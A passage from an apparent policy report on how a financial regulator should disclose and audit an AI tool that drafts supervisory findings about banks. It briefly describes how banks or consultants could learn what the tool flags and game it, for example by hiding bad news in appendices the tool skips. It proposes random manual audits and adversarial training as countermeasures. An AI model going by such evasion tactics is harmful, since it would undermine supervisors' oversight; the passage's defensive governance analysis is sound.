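The public can see the tool's purpose, its tier, the kinds of documents it reads and its error rates. This lets outsiders judge whether the agency tests its tools but does little to help a bank fool one. A bank that receives a finding also learns that a tool drafted it and which documents counted against the bank. Only external reviewers see the exact instructions, alert levels and test files. Details of an uncorrected fault should stay with them too, because a bank that knew the tool skipped appendices could hide bad news there.

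This arrangement disadvantages honest banks, because a bank that can't see the instructions can't easily argue that they pushed the tool towards criticism. It has to trust the reviewer to check, so the arrangement works only if the reviewer gets the full record and has someone who can understand it.

Secrecy alone wouldn't prevent gaming, because consultants who lawfully work for several banks may gradually learn what the tool flags. The agency should assume that some banks will find out, and have examiners read the full files of, say, 20 randomly chosen banks each year without the tool. If the examiners find more weaknesses than the tool usually does, some banks may be gaming it, or it may be missing things for other reasons. CGAP also suggests adversarial training, in which a model is trained on deliberately misleading examples. For the liquidity tool, these could include plans that describe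 plenty of emergency funding when the bank's own figures show that it has already pledged the collateral.
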